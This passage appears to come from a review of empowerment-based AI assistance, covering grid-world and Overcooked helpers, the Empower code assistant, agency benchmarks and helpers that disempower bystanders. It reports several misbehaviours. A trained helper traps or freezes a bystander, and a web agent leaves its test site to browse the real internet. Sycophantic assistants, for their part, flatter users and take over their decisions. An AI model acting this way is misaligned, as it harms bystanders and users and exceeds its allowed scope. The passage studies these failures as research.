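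Over 20 steps, the recipient can get from any square to any other. The recipient's score is therefore log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, wherever it stands, if we ignore the square that the helper takes up. Blocking the corridor removes five squares and lowers the score to 4.64 bits, so the helper stays out of the way.

The discount factor matters because the recipient's options shrink only after it enters the corridor. A helper that gives little weight to later steps has less reason to prevent this. Giving later steps more weight therefore made the helper worse, as long as it measured options over a short horizon.

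Many places where people want to be, such as a bed or a seat in the middle of a row, are dead ends in this sense. A longer horizon solves the problem only if the recipient can leave before it ends.

The second setting was a foraging game in which two agents had to cooperate to collect apples. The helper trained on choices did about as well as one trained on the recipient's reward. In the third setting, a game of tag, pursuers chased the recipient while helpers tried to protect it. Here the helpers trained on choices did better than those trained on the recipient's reward.

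That last result seems odd at first, because no helper can earn the recipient more reward than one with the same possible actions and information that maximises that reward perfectly. The helpers trained on the reward must therefore have learned badly, probably because their signal was *sparse*. The recipient is caught only occasionally, so most steps give a helper no indication of whether it is doing well. A measure of options is *dense*, meaning that it changes from step to step, for instance as pursuers close in and leave the recipient fewer ways to run.

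In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any score for states, leaves the best policy unchanged. This is a standard way to make a sparse reward denser, and Φ could be the recipient's empowerment. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the helper immediately opens a door, which permanently raises empowerment from 1 bit to 2. The helper earns 0.98 for that step and −0.02 at every later step, for a discounted total of −1. If it leaves the door shut forever, it earns −0.01 at every step, which also totals −1. The early bonus makes it easier for the helper to discover the door during training, but whether opening it is worthwhile depends only on the recipient's real reward.

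A helper trained in this way would have been the right comparison in the game of tag. Without that comparison, the result supports using a measure of options to speed up learning, but it gives no reason to prefer the measure to the reward itself when the reward is available.

### More blocks, and a kitchen

Myers and colleagues tested ESR, their method for effective empowerment, in a harder version of the block world, with five, seven and ten blocks as well as the original two. They compared ESR with Du and colleagues' empowerment method and with the goal-inferring helper from the same study, which had access to a model of the world. They also compared it with a helper that inferred the recipient's reward from behaviour.

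With two blocks, ESR and the older empowerment method earned similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. ESR did clearly better when there were more blocks, while the older method did worse than a helper that moved blocks at random. The two helpers that inferred a goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version. This is the closest thing to a replication of the 2020 result, and the older method's advantage disappeared with a few more blocks.

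The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that the helper saw as images. The simulated recipient had learned to cook by imitation, and the helper moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The average rewards in three kitchen layouts were as follows.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
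| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR was the best helper in every layout, beating the random helper by 21% to 40%. This is solid evidence that a helper can be somewhat useful in a fairly complex game without a reward from the game.

The comparison with reward inference is much less informative, because ESR beat a version of reward inference that didn't work. In two layouts the reward-inference helper did about as well as random movement, and in Cramped Room it earned little more than half as much as random movement did. A helper that had learned anything useful about the reward should not lose to random actions, so something must have gone wrong in training, either in estimating the reward or in learning to act on it.

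The random helper's score is also high enough to suggest that the recipient could cook fairly well without much help. In a small kitchen, much of the helper's job may be to keep out of the way. There is no comparison with a helper trained on the game's actual score. If such a helper scored 95 in Cramped Room, ESR would have achieved most of the possible gain, but if it scored 200, ESR would have achieved only about a sixth.

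In one scene from Coordination Ring, the ESR helper waited for the recipient to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to the same pot, even though a second pot was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that the helper was following the recipient's lead, which gives the recipient's actions more effect. A helper trained on the score might well have filled the fuller pot first. Which choice is more helpful depends on whether the recipient wants the meal sooner or wants to decide how to make it, and the score measures only how quickly meals are made.

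ESR also benefits indirectly from the recipient's goals. Effective empowerment counts only what the recipient tends to do, and this recipient tended to cook. Most of the later states it influenced therefore involved food, so raising its influence mostly meant helping it cook. ESR and reward inference thus learn from the same behaviour. Although ESR does not specify a goal, it would help a recipient much less if the recipient wandered around the kitchen without one.

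### Newer helpers that infer goals

Du and colleagues' strongest result was that goal inference failed when the list of candidate goals was long. Their long list had as many candidates as there were squares in a small grid. The Minecraft helper of Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) handled far more candidates, so length alone does not explain the failure.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan. When it had to infer the plan from the simulated human's actions, the first version didn't help at all, and even after careful tuning PPO did only 7% of the building. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lowered the reward, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm learns to predict the human's actions and the reward, and uses those predictions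 to plan. The simulated human and this helper together completed 80% of the house on average, compared with 71% for the simulated human alone.

PPO had the same information and reward, but it failed because it had to learn to predict and act at the same time from a noisy signal. The poor results of reward inference in Overcooked could have a similar cause, but the scores are not enough to tell.

Real players also needed fewer actions with the new helper than without one. They rated it almost as helpful as an expert human assistant, and considerably more helpful than a helper trained mainly by imitation. The new helper could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

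A helper that measures options would be close to useless in this task. A player can place any of nine kinds of block at an empty position within reach, but can only break the block at a full one. An empty building site therefore offers the most options one step ahead, and every block the helper places removes some. Over a longer horizon the numbers even out, but the measure still gives the house the player wants no more weight than any of the vast number of other arrangements. The player can already build any of them and lacks only the time.

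Two papers from 2026 address weaknesses in older forms of goal inference. *MindZero* (2026) trains a helper to generate its own guesses about a person's goal at every step, rather than choose from a list. In one test, a person has to put together two blocks of particular colours, and the score is how much the helper speeds this up. A late guess leaves little time to help, but an early wrong guess can carry a large penalty, because the helper works towards the wrong goal and later has to change course.

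*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) studies people and robots that share control, as in Lunar Lander. Its method is based on the particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses and revises them as evidence comes in. According to the paper, copilots that don't infer the task improve individual actions but cannot plan a series of subtasks. Du and colleagues' copilot fits that description, since it steadied the lander very well but had no information about where it should land.

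### Where each approach does better

The experiments differ most in what kept the recipient from its goal. In the block world and the door world, it was an obstacle that only the helper could remove, and removing it was useful for almost any goal. A helper that increases the recipient's measured options does well there because it doesn't need to know the recipient's goal. In Minecraft, the recipient needed help with the work itself, and which work is useful depends on the goal.

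Researchers designed the first kind of task to show that measuring options can work, which is reasonable for a first test but gives little evidence of how common such tasks are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' randomly generated environments, where nobody had placed a door to be opened, give some indication. Their measures of influence and goal attainment agreed on the best of 50 starting states only about half the time, which is far more often than chance but far less often than the apple worlds would suggest.

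How long a wrong guess delays the person matters just as much. In the centre of Du and colleagues' grid, the person needed 2.57 steps when goal inference worked and 4.8 with the empowerment helper. If a wrong guess uses up the full 1,000 steps, as it did in the experiment, goal inference is faster on average only if it fails less than about once in 450 trials. But if the person could complain and have the block moved, adding ten steps, goal inference would be faster even with a failure rate of 22%. The case for measuring options is therefore strongest where mistakes are hard to reverse, and much weaker where a person can simply tell the helper about a mistake.

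Simulated recipients can't tell the helper anything, which may put goal inference at a disadvantage. The person in the block world never pointed at its goal or took a detour to signal its intention. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a class of assistance games in which several actions are equally good for the task, which limits what standard inference can learn about the goal. But if the person chooses among those actions to signal the goal, and the robot expects this, the robot can identify the goal after a single step.

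Simulation also favors both approaches in other ways. A simulated recipient has one goal and pursues it consistently, which makes the goal easier to infer. It also makes good use of any new option and never finds the extra choice tiresome. Among the helpers that measure options, only the lunar lander copilot was tested with real people in these experiments, and it also had a task reward. Yang and colleagues add that earlier work on such helpers mostly involved one helper and one simulated user, with nobody else who could be affected.

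A fairer test would vary how much of the recipient's difficulty comes from obstacles and how much from work the recipient could do itself. It would give every helper the same observations and amount of training, and would include a helper trained on the true reward with a dense signal. For now, the results support using the recipient's goal when the helper knows it, or can infer it reliably and correct its mistakes easily. Otherwise, clearing obstacles is reasonable, provided that the horizon is long enough and the recipient is not trying to settle somewhere with few options.

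## Language model assistants trained to leave decisions to the user

A language model that helps someone write code or text has few obstacles to remove. Like the house-building helper in Minecraft, it mostly does work the user could also do, and the user no longer decides the parts it writes. Ellis and colleagues designed a training method, Empower, to address this problem. Their assistant suggests code while a programmer types, and is trained to write only the parts that involve no real decision.

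### How Empower chooses where to stop

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, based on the text so far. If the model finds a stretch of code very likely, almost anyone would have written it at that point, so it contains little of the programmer's own choice. Training uses this as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at some point.
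2. Have a language model calculate the probability of the next token in the program, then of the next two together, the next three, and so on.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability is above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold set in advance.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch after the cut and then stop.

Suppose the programmer has typed `for i in range(` and the finished program continues as in the table. The probabilities are invented.

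| Next piece of code | Its probability | Probability of the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|
| `len(nums)):` | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New line and indent | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| `if` | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| `nums[i]` | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| `==` | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| `target` | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With η at 0.32, the total probability has to stay above 0.80. The assistant learns to finish the first line and stop before `if`, where the programmer has to decide what the loop will do. With η at 4, the limit is 0.0625 and the assistant continues through `==`, choosing both the kind of statement and the comparison.

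Small uncertainties also add up. Even if every token has a probability of 0.99, the stretch ends after 22 tokens when η is 0.32, so the assistant sometimes stops where there is nothing to decide.

The method needs only existing text, not ratings, a reward or a list of possible goals. The model that calculates the probabilities is given the code but not the problem the code is meant to solve. Otherwise it might assign a step a high probability just because the problem calls for it.

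### How closely this follows empowerment

Let A be what the user would write next and S the file that results, both given the text so far. The user's effective empowerment over this single step is

I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S) ≤ H(A).

Ellis and colleagues estimate H(A) from one sample as −log₂ of the probability that a language model assigns to the text the user actually wrote. They therefore treat likely text as carrying little empowerment, so the assistant can write it with little loss to the user. This reasoning relies on an inequality and then two approximations, using one sample in place of an average and a language model in place of the user. It doesn't prove that the trained assistant maximises anyone's empowerment.

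Over one step the inequality is also an equality, because the new file contains what the user just wrote, which makes H(A|S) zero. That leaves only the entropy of the user's next action, which is the immediate choice measure of Franzmeyer and colleagues. It has the same weakness here as in the four-room example, because it ignores whether different actions lead to different results. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable `total`, `result` or `s`, the choice of name has an entropy of 1.58 bits, compared with only 1 bit for an even choice between two algorithms. Empower would leave the name to the programmer, which takes a few extra keystrokes.

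The opposite mistake is more serious. Suppose programmers write `<` in some loop 95% of the time and `<=` otherwise, so the choice has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. With η at 0.32, training stretches that contain `<` can continue past it, while those that contain `<=` stop just before it. The assistant learns to write `<`, even for a programmer who needs `<=`, for whom this may be the most important choice in the program. Low entropy means that people rarely differ at this point, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters when they do.

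*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) gives some idea of what this could do outside programming. It compared the real choices of 1,000 Facebook users with those of AI agents acting for them, some of them personalised. The agents pushed choices towards typical options and narrowed the range each person explored. They were not Empower agents, but they also tended to pick what is likely. A programmer can reject a suggestion, but Ellis and colleagues propose extending their method to agents that take predictable actions automatically. Once such an agent has booked the usual restaurant, the user has less room to change their mind.

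People seem to decide what to delegate based on its consequences rather than its predictability. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), many respondents wanted AI to do large parts of a task but leave consequential decisions or final approval to them. They were happy to hand over more routine work completely. For example, 70.4% of responses about translation described the AI doing the task by itself. But a page can be translated in many ways, so a strict predictability threshold would probably stop the assistant within a sentence or two.

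An assistant can use the stakes to decide when to stop and defer to the user. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested an agent that gave control back only when it detected a possible privacy risk. Users felt more in control and recognised sensitive information more often than with an agent that acted alone or one that needed approval at every step. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as a risk. Much of Empower's appeal is that it avoids this judgement.

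### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small assistants on attempts at 4,138 competitive programming questions. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, rather than people, wrote the attempts, and it also played the programmer in the tests. Each test ran for up to 50 rounds. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and added up to 10 tokens of its own. The table shows the share of 554 new problems solved.

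| Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens | No extra training | No extra training, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

The October 2025 abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the gains in the detailed results are smaller. Compared with the 20-token baseline in the table, they range from 93% to 151% and average 117%. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the training text and simulated the programmer, they ranged from 31% to 191% and averaged 98%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

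Empower still solved the most problems with all three assistants and both simulated programmers, although its smallest lead (21.8% against 19.8%) could easily be due to chance. Short suggestions alone don't explain the result, because the Llama programmer accepted suggestions more often from assistants limited to 10 tokens than from Empower, but solved fewer problems with them.

The set-up favoured a cautious assistant because the simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the file. One accepted bug could ruin the whole attempt, whereas a real programmer would delete the bug.

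More basically, Ellis and colleagues never tested the simulated programmer working alone. The assistants were smaller models than the programmer, so some may have made its work worse, and Empower may have done well partly by interfering less. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) suggests this worry is realistic. It compared models doing seven work tasks themselves with models guiding a worker. On three tasks the worker did better alone than with guidance from any of the models, and only one model's guidance beat no guidance on average. The best model at doing the tasks itself was not the best guide on five of the seven.

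### Eighteen real programmers

Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower. The other was not, and it could write at most 20 tokens at a time.

| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
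|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted Empower's suggestions at a 31% higher rate, and Empower made 38% fewer suggestions. The preference for Empower corresponds to 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 for this preference matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. The difference in relevance could be due to chance.

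Participants preferred Empower, the assistant that did less for them. The averages work out to about 17 accepted suggestions per participant from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. If accepted suggestions were of typical length, Empower contributed less than half as much code as the other assistant. The published results don't show whether Empower helped anyone solve the problem.

It is harder to say that people liked the assistant because it left decisions to them. The study used η = 4, which participants in a pilot had tended to prefer, instead of the 0.32 used in the simulations. At that setting, a training stretch can include three choices between two equally likely options without using up its budget, so the assistant could learn to complete far more than the obvious. The comparison assistant also interrupted more often and at greater length, which may also explain the preference.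 An untrained assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions would have been a better test of the stopping rule.

### Estimating an agent's influence from text

Empower never measures how much influence the user ends up with. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner measured influence in text, but it was the language model's own influence on its surroundings. Their estimator, EELMA, uses much the same contrastive networks as ESR, but first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Simple counting would treat two differently worded descriptions of the same position as different states. When the researchers reworded the descriptions in a small grid world, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for EELMA.

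One study compared four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, to see whether agents with more influence also do better at their tasks. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, apparently because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

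The exceptions show that influence can be useless. One model got a high influence score on the Reddit tasks because in 40% of its attempts it left the test site and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones. This was because they kept inventing invalid commands, and the estimator counted the varied error messages as influence. Applied to users, the estimator could also give a high score to someone whose muddled questions drew a different muddled answer each time.

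EELMA may be more useful for spotting key moments. When an agent had to find a password and log in to a site's administration panel, entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average and invalid attempts scored −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is estimation error.)

### Whether assistants leave important decisions to users

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants' behaviour directly. It scores 25 models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. One of these behaviours, deferring important decisions, is close to Empower's aim. The simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason the model should decide, such as being under stress.

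The average score was 39%. Developers' averages ranged from 60% for Anthropic's models to 18% for xAI's. A typical answer expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Models that supported agency in one way didn't always do so in another. Anthropic's models had the lowest score, 25%, for going along with users' unusual values instead of steering them towards conventional ones.

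These scores depend on a debatable view of agency, since someone who asks for a decision may have good reasons for wanting one. The researchers used another language model to assign the scores and compared them with scores from 468 people. The model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, so people evidently don't share a clear idea of what supporting agency looks like.

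More recent models still do poorly on tests of this kind. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that models scored relatively low on user agency and cognition, especially on avoiding intrusion into users' own planning. No model passed one particular planning criterion, but according to the paper, the criterion itself may be at fault.

### How users rate conversations that reduce their agency

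*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, found that users gave higher ratings when the assistant took over their decisions, so having options and being satisfied did not go together. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A conversation had *disempowerment potential* if it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values.

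Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send the assistant's messages word for word.

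These users hadn't lost any options, because they could have written something else, so empowerment in the original sense would miss the problem. Effective empowerment might detect it, since a user who always sends the suggested message adds almost nothing of their own. But it would give the same low score to someone who read each draft carefully and agreed with it. Sharma and colleagues care about the difference between these two users, and define disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their values.

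Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where a user had made judgements or taken actions that went against their values.

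That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", were among the signs used to identify those cases. People who have said they regret something are unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs up. The higher ratings for potential harm have other explanations too. Users had often asked for this kind of help, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

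*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Talking to a model that readily took their side made them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. All of them could still have apologised, so counting their options would not have revealed any harm.

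People may judge differently when they look back over a longer period. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) showed participants a report on how often they had asked AI subjective personal questions. When asked for one change they would make, 19 of 52 people said they would ask such questions less, which was the most common answer. But when they chose between an AI that tells them what to do and one that helps them reach their own conclusion, the largest group wanted an equal balance of the two.

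The programmers who preferred Empower seem to contradict the users who liked being told what to do. One likely reason is that bad decisions become visible sooner in code. A programmer sees a wrong guess at once and has to delete it, whereas bad advice about a relationship may take months to do damage, and the user may never trace it back to the conversation. If so, immediate ratings would favour leaving decisions to the user mainly in work where mistakes show up quickly.

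*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six ways of slowing down a writing assistant, some of which made users contribute more themselves. All six made the 24 participants feel that the text was more their own, but also increased their workload and the time they needed. Someone who rates an assistant by its speed will count the extra work and time as a fault.

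Developers use people's ratings to build *preference models*, which score an assistant's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, did little to change how common disempowering answers were. More specific training may do better. After adding training data on relationship guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in such conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6, and improvements in other areas too.

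## When the helper affects several agents

A helper in a home, office or hospital will affect bystanders as well as its recipient. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built Disempower-Grid to test the effect on bystanders. It is a collection of small worlds, each with a helper, one recipient and one bystander. A 2026 revision adds a formal definition of the harm to bystanders and 400 automatically generated grids.

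### How a helper disempowers a bystander

In one hand-designed grid, the recipient starts in a corner behind boxes that only the helper can move, and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. Each person earns a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. Both can stand on the star at the same time, so they have nothing to compete for.

A helper trained to increase the recipient's empowerment pushed a box aside and left it in the hallway, trapping the bystander. The recipient would have gained just as much if the helper had stepped out of the way without touching the box. The helper could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but doing so would not have increased its reward.

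The same thing happened with three other measures of the recipient's options: discrete choice, entropic choice and the variance of end states. A helper that could push boxes but not pull them helped the recipient less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, the helper could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on.

The revised version defines this harm by comparison with a *reference helper*. Let J(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time, when the helper follows policy π. The helper *disempowers* the bystander if

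D = J(π_ref) − J(π)

is greater than zero, where π_ref is the reference helper's policy. For the hand-designed grids, the reference was a helper that acted at random.

This definition covers neglect as well as blocking, and Yang and colleagues observed both. Suppose a bystander is stuck behind a box that a random helper, used as the reference, would eventually knock aside. A helper that spends all its time on the recipient leaves the box where it is. The bystander has lost nothing since the start, but has less influence than it would have had with the random helper. If the reference were a helper that did nothing, only blocking would count. Many people would accept neglect from a robot that works for someone else, but would not accept being shut in a hallway, so it matters whether a reported rate includes neglect, blocking or both.

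A theorem gives a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Call an action a *local tradeoff* if it raises the recipient's empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how much more often the helper takes such actions than the reference helper does, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two helpers. Then

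D ≥ η · δ_B − ε,

so the helper disempowers the bystander whenever η · δ_B is greater than ε. If the helper takes four extra tradeoff actions that each cost the bystander at least 0.5 bits, and the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, its net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

The theorem amounts to little more than the statement that a loss larger than every offsetting gain is a net loss. It assumes that the helper picks tradeoff actions and doesn't predict when it will. The recipient's gain, δ_U, doesn't appear in the result. It matters only because a helper that maximises the recipient's empowerment will look for actions with a high δ_U. The more useful part of the analysis identifies where to expect such actions, which is at bottlenecks that the helper can close.

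### What the generated grids show

In the 400 generated grids, helpers that maximised the recipient's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on what the helper could do. Helpers that used goal inference did so in 49% to 96% of cases. Maximising empowerment was therefore less harmful to bystanders, although neither approach was safe.

The label "goal inference" is misleading here, because this helper is given the recipient's goal. That makes it closer to direct reward specification, and wrong guesses can't explain its high rates. A likely reason is that a recipient with a known destination needs only one clear route, so the helper can leave boxes anywhere else. A helper that maximises empowerment has to keep more of the space around the recipient open, and the bystander can use some of that space too.

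The power to freeze the bystander can raise or lower these rates. Freezing removes all the bystander's influence for four steps, so a helper that freezes often will do more harm. But a random reference helper with the same power will also freeze the bystander sometimes, which lowers the standard of comparison. A trained helper that is busy moving boxes may then look harmless by comparison. Freezing can also replace a worse harm, since a helper that needs the bystander out of the way briefly can freeze it instead of leaving a box in a corridor permanently.

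The rates are weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere. The program that generates the grids looks for a starting square with few free neighbours, puts the recipient there and surrounds it with boxes. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The recipient therefore starts with almost no options to lose, while the bystander starts with a clear route that the helper can obstruct. If both started out stuck, moving boxes might well help them both.

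The estimates of empowerment are also rough. Both people follow fixed shortest-path planners, so their actual behaviour is almost entirely predictable, and their effective empowerment in the strict sense would be close to zero. Yang and colleagues avoid this by calculating as if everyone moved at random. Their program tries each possible first action, lets all the agents move randomly for the remaining steps, and calculates how much the first action reveals about the square where the person ends up. An estimate based on random actions is a lower bound on empowerment, not on effective empowerment as the 2025 version states, because a random policy can easily have more influence than the policy a person actually follows.

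Like the sampling methods described earlier, this estimate tends to miss distant options. Suppose a person in a long corridor can step left or right. After one step, their choice gives 1 bit of information about their position. If the second step is random, the first choice gives only 0.5 bits about the final position, even though the person could have controlled both steps. The study may therefore have missed some of the harm that matters most to a bystander who is trying to get somewhere.

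### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts, but all of them used the hallway grid, which the researchers had designed around a bottleneck. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, and only the locations of the key and the star varied. A helper that served only the recipient disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts (96%), far more often than in the generated grids. In the four exceptions, the star was in the hallway.

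In those 106 layouts, a helper trained on the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect on it in the rest. It significantly increased the bystander's reward and significantly reduced the recipient's, compared with the helper that served the recipient alone. In one layout that the revised version presents in detail, both people still did better than with a random helper.

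The recipient loses out because the helper maximises the sum of both agents' empowerment. Suppose freeing the recipient would add 2 bits to its empowerment but put a box where it reduces the bystander's by 2.5 bits. The sum would fall by 0.5 bits, so the helper leaves the recipient in the corner. The helper might often avoid this conflict by choosing, from the actions that serve the recipient about equally well, the one that is best for the bystander. In the hallway, this rule would favour stepping aside over pushing the box, and the recipient would be no worse off.

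Where a real conflict remains, someone has to decide how much a recipient should give up for other people. Yang and colleagues suggest that a helper that accepts this loss may be closer to what society wants, but they leave the question open. They also note that computing the sum requires the helper to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of people grows.

### Three ways to combine people's options

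One person's options often depend on what another person does. Suppose two people stand in the hall of the four-room example and each room holds only one person. They press their buttons at the same moment, and if they want the same room, a coin toss decides who gets in. If each is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, each person reaches the room they want with probability 7/8. At ζ = 2, each person's individual power is log₂(4 × (7/8)²) = 1.61 bits, compared with 2 bits for someone alone in the building.

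A helper that served only one person would always let that person in first. The recipient would then have 2 bits and the bystander, who gets their room three times in four, would have 1.17 bits. The coin toss has the higher total, 3.23 bits to 3.17. It also comes out ahead if only the worse-off person's score counts, a rule that Alamdari and colleagues proposed as one of their objectives.

Heitzig and Potham propose a third rule for combining individual power. Their *aggregate power* is

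P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all the people, I is each person's individual power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much weight the least powerful receive. For one person, P is simply ξ times I. With ξ = 2, P is 2.23 for the coin toss and 1.94 when one person always goes first, so this rule also favours the coin toss.

If a person can effectively attain n goals, then I = log₂ n, and that person adds 1/n^ξ to the sum. With ξ = 1, someone with one attainable goal adds 1, someone with two adds ½, and someone with a hundred adds 0.01. The helper tries to minimize the sum, so it gains most by helping people with few attainable goals and gains almost nothing by giving more to someone who already has a hundred.

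The three rules come apart when one person's loss pays for other people's gains. Suppose k + 1 people each have 1 bit, which is a choice between two sure outcomes. The helper can take one person down to 0 bits and give the k others as much power as it likes. Before the change, the sum inside P is (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person with 0 bits alone contributes 1, and the others contribute at least a little more. If (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, the change must therefore increase the sum and lower P, however much the others gain. This condition is the same as

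k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 2, no gain to three other people, however large, makes up for one person losing their last bit of choice. With ξ = 3, the same is true for seven other people.

A plain sum of bits gives no such protection. The table shows how much power each of the k others must end up with for the change to be acceptable under each rule.

| Others who gain | Sum of bits | P with ξ = 2 | Worst-off person |
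|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 2 bits | Never | Never |
| 3 | More than 1.33 bits | Never | Never |
| 4 | More than 1.25 bits | More than 2 bits | Never |
| 10 | More than 1.10 bits | More than 1.26 bits | Never |
| 100 | More than 1.01 bits | More than 1.02 bits | Never |

Even the plain sum is somewhat cautious, because it adds logarithms. If the helper takes one person from two options to one, it has to more than double another person's options to compensate, from two to over four. If the rule added the numbers of options instead, an increase from two to over three would be enough.

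P protects each person less as the group grows. If everyone starts at 1 bit and ξ = 2, no gain to three people can outweigh one person's loss of all choice, but a gain of 0.03 bits each to a hundred people can. Protecting one person's last bit against any gain to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. The helper would then refuse almost every compromise. If one person fell from 1 bit to 0.9, the equivalent of going from 2 options to 1.87, no gain to three others could make up for it.

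How much power the others already have also matters. If they start at 5 bits instead of 1 and ξ is 2, their combined gains can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit only if there are more than 768 others.

### Whether such strong protection is justified

Heitzig and Potham derive the form of P from a list of axioms, much as they do for individual power. Most are uncontroversial, such as the axiom that it does not matter which person is which. The list also includes either an axiom that favours transfers from more to less powerful people or one that rules out certain trades.

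Neither of those two axioms is really necessary. Another axiom, *disempowerment focus*, requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. This axiom rules out a plain sum, which would become infinite, and together with the uncontroversial axioms it produces the same formula. But the axioms allow any positive ξ, and a person's last bit is protected only if ξ is high enough. With ξ = 0.5, one other person's rise from 1 bit to more than 2.54 can make up for someone losing their last bit.

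The paper concedes that its aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defends it with the idea that every individual has some minimal rights. There is also a good practical argument for it. Individual power has no upper limit, since a long enough list of goals can make anyone's score arbitrarily high. Under a plain sum, a helper could therefore justify taking away one person's last choice by giving someone else enough options they will never use. Under P, one person's gains can add only a limited amount.

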